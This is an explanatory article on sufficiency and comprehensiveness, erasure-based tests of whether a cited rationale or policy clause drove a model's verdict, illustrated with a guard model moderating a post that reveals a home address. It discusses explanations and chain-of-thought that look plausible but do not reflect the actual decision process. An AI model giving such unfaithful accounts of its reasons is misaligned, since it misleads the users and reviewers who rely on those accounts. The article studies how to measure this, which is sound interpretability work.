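# Sufficiency and comprehensiveness: testing whether a cited moral or policy principle drove a model's decision

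## What it means for a cited principle to explain a decision

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures from research on explaining text-processing models, test how much a stated ground for a model's decision contributed to that decision. Both use erasure, which means deleting, masking or replacing part of the model's input and watching how the output changes. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence in its original verdict when the stated ground is removed, and sufficiency is the fall when everything else is removed. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built both into *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that point to the evidence behind their outputs, such as the sentences that make a film review negative. The stated ground can also be a principle, such as a moral rule, policy clause or legal provision that a model names as its reason for a verdict.

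Suppose a social media platform uses a language model to moderate posts, and a user publishes a private person's street, house number and town. The model outputs "remove" and cites the platform's privacy clause. Meta's *Privacy Violations* policy has such a clause. It forbids sharing other people's full private residential addresses, with exceptions that include posts that help to find a missing person and the official residences of high-ranking public officials. The model's output is also realistic, since *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard model (a classifier that checks text or actions against a safety taxonomy or a supplied policy) that writes one overall analysis and then the identifiers of the rules it finds violated.

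Citing a ground for a decision can also be a legal duty in the European Union. When a hosting service removes a post for breaching its terms, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union text) requires it to tell the user which "contractual ground" and facts it "relied on" and, where applicable, how it used automated means. Online platforms must also send these statements to a public database. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database does not contain the posts themselves, so an outsider can see which ground a platform named but cannot rerun the decision without that ground.

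Determining whether the model relied on the privacy clause is the difficult part. A reviewer can check in a minute whether the clause covers the post, but rereading the post will not show whether the clause affected the model's output.

Philosophers draw the same distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a corrupt Chancellor introduces a sugar tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may also reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it but not her motivating reason. The entry also allows for a third kind of reason, which explains an action without favouring it or motivating anyone. Guard models provide clear examples. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) revealed prompts gradually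 to four guard models and tracked the probability of "unsafe". The phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it to another position could reverse the outcome. The phrase's position therefore explains the verdict without being a reason to block the prompt.

Cases with two good reasons are harder. Someone can have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them, a point central to Donald Davidson's 1963 argument that reasons are causes. Suppose the post with the address also threatens the resident, so that a harassment clause and the privacy clause both justify removing it. A model that cites privacy has given a sound justification, but the threat alone may have produced the verdict.

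The question is causal and doesn't require a model to have motives. We ask whether the verdict, or the confidence behind it, would have been different if what the model cited had been absent or different. The citation in the example implies both that the address in the post mattered and that the clause mattered. If a model removes every home address it sees, whatever the policy, the first claim is true and the second is false. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) write in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* that "citing the rule and adjudicating against it are separable". They found a guard close to this description, which received the rule and usually cited the right clause but barely changed its verdict when they swapped that clause for a permissive counterpart.

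### Rationale, faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale is the part of the input, or the stated reason, that someone gives as the basis for a model's decision. DeYoung and colleagues use the word narrowly, for snippets of the input that support an output. Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, also include explanations that a model writes in new words. In the example, the street address is an extracted rationale and the sentence "this post breaks the privacy clause" is a written one. Gurrapu and colleagues define rationalization as justifying a model's output, which a text can do without describing anything that happened inside the model.

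Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard treatment of the gap between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what led the model to its output. To show how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, they describe a system with an added component that learned to write explanations from examples written by people. Training makes the component better at writing what a person would write, but doesn't guarantee that the text is connected to the decision. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for that judge, who would trust it when they shouldn't.

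The reverse failure is also possible. Some methods turn a model's internal activity into text, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this text could preserve the activity perfectly in a code that no person can read.

Jacovi and Goldberg drew some fairly strict rules for testing from this distinction. A test of faithfulness should not use human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. It should not use human-provided correct answers either, because wrong decisions have explanations too. Suppose the moderation model removes a post that gives the address of an ambassador's official residence and again cites the privacy clause. Under a policy like Meta's, the removal is a mistake and the citation is a bad justification.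 The citation may still accurately explain the decision, if the model was influenced by the clause but not by its exception. A team that handles appeals would want to know that, and a test that marked the explanation down for supporting a wrong decision would hide it.

They extend the warning to usefulness with an invented case, in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer, yet every highlight misreports what the model responded to. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly lists utility as a quality separate from plausibility and faithfulness. A removal notice that cites the privacy clause can have utility in this sense because it leads the user to delete the address and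 post again, whichever feature of the post triggered the removal. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) calls the distinction foundational and applies it to a newer kind of explanation, the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg's other main claim is that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the process it explains, so it loses information, and for some inputs the two will diverge. Anyone who sets a yes-or-no standard can therefore find a counterexample and declare the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg saw this repeatedly in the literature, thought it unproductive, and proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. The moderation model's privacy citations, for example, might be much more faithful for addresses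 typed out in full than for pins on a map. Jacovi and Goldberg left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness and how much is enough. The second gap is serious when the citation appears in a notice that a user can contest.

Jacovi and Goldberg also noticed that tests of faithfulness rely on assumptions that researchers seldom state. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Two moderation models could agree on every ordinary post while one depends on the clause and the other only on the address. Their verdicts would differ only once someone altered the clause, which is a good reason to test on altered inputs. Erasure relies on a different assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg declined to endorse this one. It can easily fail when the input combines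 a rule and a case, because the privacy clause should matter only when the post contains private information.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Every sufficiency or comprehensiveness score is calculated from a number that represents the model's confidence in a verdict. A classifier with two labels, "remove" and "keep", computes a raw score for each label. A standard function called the softmax then converts the raw scores into probabilities, which are positive numbers that add up to one, with the higher score getting the higher probability.

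At each point in a text, a language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next and converts the scores to probabilities. To get a verdict, a researcher asks for a one-word answer and looks at the probabilities for that word. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) keeps only the scores of two label tokens, one for "unsafe" and one for "safe", and rescales them to add up to one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express "yes" and does the same for "no", since each answer can be written in several ways. The same paper notes that the sampled yes or no discards most of the information in these probabilities. For example, erasing the address might lower the probability of "remove" from 0.98 to 0.60 without changing the printed verdict.

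However, this figure is only how much probability the model assigns to a word, which may be far from the chance that the verdict is right. *Safety Reconstructed* reports excessively high confidence in guard models that predict a verdict token whenever a harmful-looking pattern appears, even a spurious one. Rescaling also hides any probability that fell on neither label. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the verdict's probability depends on that reasoning, so a researcher has to decide whether to hold the text fixed or have the model regenerate it after the erasure.

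### Three places where a principle can sit

A principle can be part of the model's input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that take a policy and the content to classify under it. A platform can rewrite the privacy clause in its policy without retraining the models.

A principle can also affect a decision through dispositions the model acquired in training. OpenAI describes an older approach in which people label thousands of examples under a policy and the classifier infers a boundary from the labels, without ever receiving the policy. OpenAI's main reasoning models, by contrast, learn its safety policies directly in training. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two of the guards that Sadhu and colleagues tested, use a fixed taxonomy and never receive the operator's rule. If a platform's software prints "privacy clause" beside each removal by such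 a guard, the words refer to a category of content, since the guard had no clause to apply.

Finally, the principle can sit in the explanation that the model writes. This may be a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer, or a post-hoc explanation, which comes after the decision. OpenAI offers developers the chain of thought of gpt-oss-safeguard as a way to understand how the model reaches its decisions. But reasoning that comes before the answer does not necessarily come before the decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state of reasoning models at the first token of their reasoning, to predict whether the final response would refuse or comply. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95 across models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The later reasoning may still change some verdicts,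 but a privacy clause that first appears in the fourth sentence of a chain of thought may have been written after the verdict was largely determined.

Deleting text from the prompt directly changes only the first of these places. Suppose a researcher deletes the privacy clause and the model still answers "remove" just as confidently. The clause in the prompt made no difference to that verdict, but a privacy principle could still have, because the model may have learned from thousands of labelled posts to remove home addresses, and the deletion doesn't change its weights. The same result could come from a model that has learned something like the privacy clause, including its exceptions, or from one that reacts to anything that looks like a street name and number.

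The result of deleting a clause therefore depends on the default verdict, which is the one a model gives when it has no rule to apply. Deleting the clause on home addresses will show little if the default is already "remove", but its influence can appear if the default is "keep". *LPG* (2026), a paper on guard models that apply a supplied policy, reports that the models fell back on "safe" when given no policy. When given every rule except the one a case violated, however, they did not reliably switch to "safe", although that had become the correct answer. The other rules, though irrelevant to the violation, seem to have been enough to keep some of the "unsafe" verdicts in place.

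Researchers disagree about how reliable erasure is as a test. DeYoung and colleagues consider it usable because a model should become less confident when a rationale that influenced its prediction is removed. They offer their scores as a starting point and concede that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question. Critics answer that a post with the address removed, or the address alone, is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind the model did not see in training. The model's behaviour on such inputs may be arbitrary, and its confidence may fall because the text is damaged and not because the reason is missing. Others doubt that any single score can capture faithfulness, since metrics that are all meant to measure it can disagree about the same explanation. Sun's thesis similarly holds that no single form of explanation or evaluation metric is sufficient across all tasks and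 applications.

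## How sufficiency and comprehensiveness are computed, and the case for them

Both scores grew out of work on training classifiers. Zaidan and colleagues (2007) had people highlight the evidence in movie reviews and trained a classifier on the highlights as well as the labels. They also used contrast examples, copies of the reviews with the highlighted words removed. A classifier that has learned to rely on the right evidence should be less sure of its answer on the copy. According to Gurrapu and colleagues, the highlights improved results significantly, and Zaidan and colleagues suspected that collecting highlights might help more than collecting more labelled reviews.

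Lei and colleagues (2016) did the opposite and kept only the rationale. In their system, which *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) describes and reuses, a generator picks words from the input and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. Training the two together favours short selections that still allow accurate predictions. DeYoung and colleagues regard such systems as faithful by construction, since the classifier never receives the rest of the text.

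A short selection can be enough for a prediction but still leave out evidence. If a post gives a home address twice, either copy might be enough for the prediction. Yu and colleagues (2019) therefore added a second requirement, comprehensiveness, which says the rationale should include all the features the prediction needs. DeYoung and colleagues combined both of Yu and colleagues' requirements with the contrast examples from Zaidan and colleagues into scores for any model that outputs probabilities.

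### The two formulas

The definitions in ERASER are:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $x$ is the whole input, $r$ is the rationale, and $x \setminus r$ is the input without the rationale. The model is $m$, and $j$ is the class it predicts on the whole input, so $m(x)_j$ is the probability it gives that class. Both scores lie between −1 and 1.

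The class $j$ stays fixed, so if the moderation model answers "remove" on the whole post and "keep" after the address is deleted, both scores still use the probability of "remove". The formulas work equally well for a mistaken removal, because $j$ is whatever the model predicted, correct or not.

Suppose the model gives "remove" a probability of 0.92 on the whole post, 0.55 with the address erased and 0.80 with only the address left. The instructions and the privacy clause stay in the prompt each time, and the model prints "remove" in all three runs. Comprehensiveness is then 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12. The large drop without the address and the small drop with only the address suggest that the address strongly influenced the decision.

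A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident without the rationale. Suppose the model cited a sentence in which the user claims that the resident agreed to share the address. Erasing that sentence might raise the probability of "remove", and the negative score would show that the sentence had counted against the verdict. Negative sufficiency is less worrying. It means that the model is more confident with only the rationale, perhaps because the rest of the post contained reasons to keep the post up.

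Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, scored highlights that people had made in six datasets. Two of their examples show how the scores differ. In one, the task was to check a claim about the year an album came out, but the highlights left out the album's title. The model's confidence fell sharply when it was given only the highlighted words, so the rationale was insufficient. In the other, a Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, and the annotator had marked only one. Erasing the marked attack lowered the model's confidence by just 0.001 because the other attack was still there. A moderation model that cites one of two copies of an address would get a similarly poor comprehensiveness score.

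### From a ranking of tokens to a score

The formulas require a definite set of words to erase. A citation of the address provides one, but many explanation methods give every token an importance score. DeYoung and colleagues turn these scores into a rationale by taking the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, where $k$ is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset.

This rule is simple, but Zaman and Belinkov (2022) point out in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that $k$ is hard to choose when nobody has marked rationales, and that using a different $k$ for each dataset means scores can't be compared across datasets. Rationale lengths vary a lot between datasets. Carton and colleagues counted an average of about 82 marked words in movie reviews averaging 774 words, and 6.5 in Wikipedia comments averaging 52.

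DeYoung and colleagues therefore also report the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which averages a score over rationales of several lengths. They adapted it from work on image classifiers by Samek and colleagues (2016), who removed regions of an image in order of importance and tracked the output. The text version erases the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. With $B$ for the set of these bins and $r_k$ for all tokens up to and including bin $k$, the comprehensiveness version is:

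$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \left[ m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j \right]$$

Suppose the post has 100 tokens and a ranking puts the ten tokens of the address first. Erasing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 tokens lowers the probability of "remove" from 0.92 to 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40, respectively. The falls are 0.02, 0.22, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.52, which add up to 1.55. The formula divides this total by six because it also includes $k = 0$, where no tokens are erased and the fall is zero. This gives an AOPC of about 0.26.

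A plain average over the five bins, which is how Zaman and Belinkov describe the measure, would give 0.31. The extra $k = 0$ term matters more for sufficiency. Taken literally, it means keeping no tokens, so the sum includes the full drop in the model's predicted probability when the input is empty. Researchers also choose different bins. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, used 2%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Two AOPC figures are comparable only if they use the same bins and divisor.

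### What the model does with an empty post

Suppose the moderation model gives "remove" a probability of 0.30 when the post is empty. The text of the post then accounts for a rise of 0.62, from 0.30 to 0.92, and a comprehensiveness of 0.37 should be read against that rise. Carton and colleagues call it the null difference and use it to normalise both scores. Writing $\varnothing$ for the empty input and $D$ for the null difference, their formulas reduce to:

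$$D = m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j$$

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{D}$$

$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\text{sufficiency}}{D}$$

They also set negative differences to zero and clip the results to between 0 and 1. Normalised sufficiency reverses the direction of the ERASER score, so higher is better for both normalised measures.

In the example, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.37 / 0.62, or about 0.60, and normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.12 / 0.62, or about 0.81. Erasing the address removes about 60% of the confidence that the post adds, and the address alone preserves about 81% of it. Treated as contributions of the address, these shares add up to more than 100%, but they don't have to add up to 100%. The rest of the post also contains some evidence for removal, since it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.55 by itself. It adds less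 once the address has brought the probability to 0.80.

Normalisation matters most when a model has a strong default. Carton and colleagues studied a classifier that labels Wikipedia comments as attacks or non-attacks and answers "no attack" on empty input. People had marked the attacks, so the rationale for a harmless comment was often empty. Without normalisation, this empty rationale looked almost perfectly sufficient. After normalisation, the rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than empty input. A moderation model that defaults to "keep" has the same problem. If it keeps an empty post with probability 0.70 and a post about gardening with probability 0.75, almost any words it cites from the gardening post will look sufficient, because even removing every word lowers the probability by only 0.05.

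In a dataset of factual claims, normalisation evened out the comprehensiveness scores for supported and refuted claims, which suggests that the gap had come from the model's bias. Normalisation did not remove the gap between positive and negative movie reviews.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) creates an empty input for a language model by keeping the instruction and leaving the space for the text blank, which measures which answer the model favours once it knows the task. For the moderation model, that would mean keeping the policy and deleting the post. The method is unreliable when the null difference is small. If the model were 0.90 confident in "remove" on an empty post, $D$ would be 0.02, and a tiny change in probability could move the normalised scores from 0 to 1.

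### ERASER's results and the random control

ERASER contains seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for the correct answers. DeYoung and colleagues trained classifiers on them and ranked the tokens using LIME, gradients and attention weights. LIME runs a classifier on many perturbed copies of a text and fits a simple, readable model to the outputs. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's numerical representation. Attention weights set how much each token contributes at a certain step inside the network. As a control, DeYoung and colleagues also ranked tokens at random and averaged the scores over ten runs.

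The table gives their results for movie reviews and for FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia passages. The faithfulness scores are AOPC values, and agreement measures how well a ranking matches the human highlights.

| Ranking | Agreement, movie reviews (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, movie reviews (higher is better) | Sufficiency, movie reviews (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness, FEVER | Sufficiency, FEVER |
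|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On movie reviews, LIME clearly beat the random ranking on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but its agreement with human highlights was only slightly above chance, the lowest of the three methods. Attention agreed better with the highlights but scored lower on comprehensiveness. These results show a gap between plausibility and faithfulness. However, LIME has an advantage on these scores because it learns from perturbed copies of the text, which is similar to how the scores are computed.

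The FEVER results show why the random-token control is necessary. Attention's sufficiency of 0.122 seems good on its own, but random tokens scored the same. What counts as a good score also depends on the dataset. On e-SNLI, where the inputs are pairs of very short sentences, LIME had the best sufficiency at 0.389, compared with 0.487 for random tokens. On movie reviews, even random tokens scored better than 0.389.

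Erasing almost anything can lower a model's confidence, partly because damaged text differs from the text it was trained on. If erasing ten other tokens from the post lowered the probability of "remove" by 0.30 on average, a fall of 0.37 from erasing the address would be weak evidence that the address mattered more than other text. If the other deletions lowered it by only 0.03, the same fall would be strong evidence.

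Chrysostomou and Aletras found that raw scores can mislead in this way. When they trained classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on another, the explanations' faithfulness scores often rose, although they had expected faithfulness to fall. The random baseline's scores rose too. With a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of pantry goods, random tokens had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.27. Three established methods scored 0.22, 0.25 and 0.27. Only attention scaled by its gradients clearly beat the baseline, at 0.51. They recommend relying on an explanation method outside the model's training domain only if it beats the random baseline.

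Basu and Chakraborty turn the comparison into a statistical test. In their illustration, a model gives "positive" a score of 0.78 for the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 on empty input. The two words therefore preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal, which is normalised sufficiency without clipping. Basu and Chakraborty then draw 50 random sets of the same number of tokens and count how many score lower than the rationale. If 46 do, the rationale's win rate is 92%.

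They call that strong evidence of faithfulness, but it is fairly modest for a single text. They compute the p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance, by adding one to the number of random sets that matched or beat the rationale and dividing by 51. Four such sets give 5/51, or about 0.10. The evidence becomes convincing when the same result holds across hundreds of texts.

They ran the test on seven language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, using four English tasks and two ways of ranking tokens. When they erased tokens by deleting them, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and ranking method had a win rate below 50%, which they class as worse than random. Most of the 18 had win rates between 40% and 50%, so many of these explanations were probably close to useless but not misleading. The 18 were mostly gradient rankings that put words such as "a"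 at the top.

They also compared raw comprehensiveness with win rates against random deletions for the reasoning steps of ten larger models. They set the pass mark at 0.5 for the raw score and 55% for the win rate, and the two measures disagreed in 53 of 120 configurations. In 49 of those, the raw score passed and the win rate failed. One model had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 on commonsense questions but a win rate of 19%. Basu and Chakraborty chose the 0.5 pass mark themselves, as DeYoung and colleagues didn't set one. A different mark would hardly make the 0.95 score good evidence, because random deletions usually scored higher.

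The choice of random material also matters, because cited text can outscore words like "the" and "of" much more easily than it can outscore details that might plausibly have been cited. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) draws its control only from the features that the model could have cited for that outcome. The equivalent for the post would be to erase other details that a moderator might plausibly cite, such as the resident's first name or the name of a nearby shop.

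### Why researchers use the scores

A practical argument for the scores is that they take little computation. Scoring a cited span takes two extra runs of the model, one without the span and one with only the span. DeYoung and colleagues contrast this with methods that measure every token separately, which would take 100 runs for a post of 100 tokens. They also mention methods that keep erasing tokens until the prediction flips. A random control with 50 random sets takes about 50 times as much computation, but Basu and Chakraborty still needed only about 15 minutes on one graphics card for 500 texts and one model.

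The scores also need only the model's outputs, so a platform can test a moderation model without access to its weights if it can obtain the probability of the verdict. It can apply the same test to a span the model cites, a LIME ranking or a moderator's own highlights, and compare the scores on one scale. The scores are graded, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

The strongest argument for erasure is that it tests what this model would have done without the address, and so avoids the human judgements that Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out. Two findings support leaving those judgements out. Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with human highlights for three models and found correlations below 0.04 in size, though with about 400 texts per model they could have missed a weak relationship. Carton and colleagues found that human rationales do not reliably score well. In five of their six datasets,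 these rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tested, than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forest. Using human highlights as the standard could therefore reward explanations that are incomplete for the model being tested.

A defender can also separate the measurement from its interpretation. A fall in the probability of "remove" from 0.92 to 0.55 is a fact about the model, even if people disagree about the explanation. The random control helps distinguish the effect of removing a reason from the effect of damaging the text, since random deletions also damage it. But it can't settle which effect caused the fall if deleting an address leaves a more unnatural sentence than deleting ten scattered words, and it doesn't help when the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores conflict.

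### The scores on current language models

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, apply the ERASER formulas almost unchanged to five language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They rank tokens with LIME and a related method, Kernel SHAP, and use bins from 10% to 50%. They tested what happens when engineers remove some of a model's attention layers to make it cheaper to run. Accuracy often held up, but the faithfulness scores got worse or fluctuated. So a platform that compresses its moderation model should repeat the test, even if the compressed version makes the same decisions.

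*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) comes close to the running example. Its guard model, ARBITER, marks the spans of a prompt that support an "unsafe" verdict. The researchers deleted increasing numbers of these spans, reran the model the same way each time and recorded the probability of "unsafe". Deleting all the cited spans lowered that probability by between 0.439 and 0.808, depending on the setting, and the average AOPC was 0.531. Falls this large make it unlikely that the cited spans were irrelevant to the verdict. Deleting uncited spans of the same length would show how much of each fall was specific to the cited ones.

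One-word verdicts are the easiest to score. If the output is a sentence or more, researchers can hold the original wording fixed and calculate the probability the model assigns to it after an erasure. They add the logarithms of the token probabilities to get a score for the whole text. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that these probabilities are easy to get when a model runs locally, as opposed to through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. This limits the claim that the scores need only outputs, since many outputs come as text without probabilities.

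Shilpika and colleagues score a prompt token by the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the response given the full prompt. The denominator is the response's probability when the token's identity is unknown, which they calculate by averaging over every token that could take its place, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each one there. The logarithm measures proportional change, so a fall from 0.92 to 0.55 and a fall from 0.10 to 0.06 get almost the same score, whereas ERASER's subtraction gives 0.37 and 0.04.

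Scoring a whole sentence also mixes up the decision with its wording. Suppose the model's notice repeats the street name. If the address is deleted from the post, the street name becomes far less probable in the notice, even if "remove" is as likely as before. Results from Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, suggest that this effect can be large. They had models write biographies from lists of facts and tested several methods of finding the facts behind a sentence. For each method, they measured how much of the sentence remained with only the selected facts, how much remained with only the other facts, and the difference between the two.

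When Rezaee and colleagues used log-probabilities, scaled so that the full prompt counts as 1 and an empty one as 0, a crude method that picks the facts with the most similar wording had a gap of 0.725 for Llama. When they instead let the model write a new biography and checked whether its meaning still implied the original sentence, the gap shrank to 0.060. They prefer the second measure because they consider it circular to use token probabilities to judge methods that work by scoring token probabilities.

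They also asked Llama to rate how important each fact was to its own sentences, which is close to asking a model to cite its reasons. The gap for these ratings was 0.066 on the test of meaning, far better than −0.244 for random selection. On log-probabilities it was −0.147, hardly better than −0.180 for random selection. The chance level need not be zero. Random selection scored below zero on both tests because it concentrated importance on a few facts, and keeping only those facts usually preserved less of a sentence than keeping all the others.

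A model could get perfect scores by citing the entire post as its rationale. Keeping only the rationale would change nothing, so sufficiency would be 0, and erasing it would leave an empty post, so comprehensiveness would be 0.62. Both scores would normalise to 1, even though the citation would be worthless. A fair comparison therefore has to limit each explanation to the same number of tokens.

When researchers use only the ranking of tokens, they can erase the same number for every method. Keeping that number equal is harder when the importance scores themselves determine how much to erase. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score. If one method gives the words of a post an average score of 0.6 and another gives them an average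 of 0.2, the first keeps three times as many words on average and may look more sufficient for that reason alone. They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that the average equals a fixed target. This preserves the order of the words and makes the expected number kept the same for every method. They then repeat the test across a range of targets, because one method may find a few words that suffice while another covers the evidence more broadly. On Llama and Mistral models, their own gradient-based method did well on the comprehensiveness version of the test, but no method dominated on the sufficiency version.

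Long lists of citations need a different adjustment. The model in the diabetes study cites tens of features for each patient, so erasing all of them would remove most of the record and reveal little about any one feature. The researchers therefore mask each cited feature separately and keep the cumulative deletion as an additional curve. They also report sufficiency as one minus the absolute change in probability, so that higher is better. Because of the absolute value, a rationale that raises the model's confidence by 0.12 gets the same score as one that lowers it by 0.12, although ERASER's formula would give them opposite signs.

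## The objection that erased inputs are unlike anything the model has seen

Erasing the address from the post might leave a sentence like "She lives at, so go and say hello." The moderation model learned from text written by people, who seldom write like that. If the probability of "remove" then falls from 0.92 to 0.55, the address may have been a reason for the verdict, or the model may respond differently to broken sentences. The problem is worse for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness, because keeping only the address leaves just a few numbers and names.

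In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much an image classifier's accuracy drops when its inputs are damaged in a way it has not seen before. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value. A classifier with an accuracy of 76.68% on intact photographs scored 0.5% on the damaged ones, but new classifiers trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the object, and most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliarity of the damaged images.

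Strange inputs can also leave confidence high when it ought to fall. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to a model's confidence, stopping before the prediction changed. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Nikola Tesla's finances. When the question was cut to "did", the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. As a rationale, "did" would have a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than the whole question's score of 0.

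The questions shrank to 2.3 words on average, while the model's answers stayed the same by design. People given the full questions scored 81 out of 100, and those given the shortened ones scored 32. Feng and colleagues attribute the model's behavior to overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be uncertain about nonsense. When they trained the models to be uncertain on shortened inputs, the shortest questions that kept the same answer grew to 5 words on average, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall. Two models can therefore do equally well on normal text and still differ greatly in what counts as a sufficient rationale.

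Feng and colleagues also partly defend erasure. One question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, practised before the Super Bowl. Deleting "Broncos" made the question unanswerable but hardly changed the model's confidence. They consider this a fault in the model that deleting single words correctly exposes. The high confidence on "did" is also a fact about the model, but it doesn't show that "did" was the reason for the answer to the full question, and that reason is what people usually want to learn from a sufficiency score.

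### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels of every image with an explanation method, replace the top-ranked ones in both the training and the test images, and train a new model from scratch. If the new model's accuracy drops, the missing pixels were probably informative. They repeat the training five times for each setting and compare the result with a random ranking. Several popular methods did no better than the random ranking.

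For the moderation model, ROAR would mean erasing the cited text from every training post and training a second model. That model might learn to remove posts because of phrases like "lives at". If it succeeded, that would show that the training data contain other clues to the right verdict. But the platform wants to know whether the model it already uses relied on the address. Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanation.

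Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data shows how much retraining can change the result. Each example has sixteen features, and only the first four depend on the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which rates the other twelve as most important. Removing those twelve quickly reduced the accuracy of the original linear model, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the four informative features began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But their formula adds the same noise to all sixteen features, so a linear model can use the twelve to cancel the noise in the four. The original model did rely on the twelve, and deletion without retraining revealed it.

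Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that retraining takes a lot of computation and can leak the correct label, because the explanation determines where the gaps are. If a method tends to mark numbers in posts that break the rules and names in posts that don't, the new model can learn the verdict from the gaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness in ROAR, which is that it favours blurry maps of pixel importance. When they altered maps without using the model or the data, the ROAR scores often improved, even though the changes could not add information about the model.

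### What people expect a score to mean

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual form of the objection is too weak. If someone replaces part of an input and a trained model's confidence falls, the replacement caused the fall. How the model would have responded if it had seen such inputs in training is a question about a different model. Their own argument is about what people take a score to mean.

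Hase and colleagues borrow an idea from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. People who see an explanation attribute some behaviour to the model, such as summarising the text before deciding. If this attribution is wrong, the explanation can mislead people even when it describes the computation correctly. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, meaning that they convey a different kind of information than people expect.

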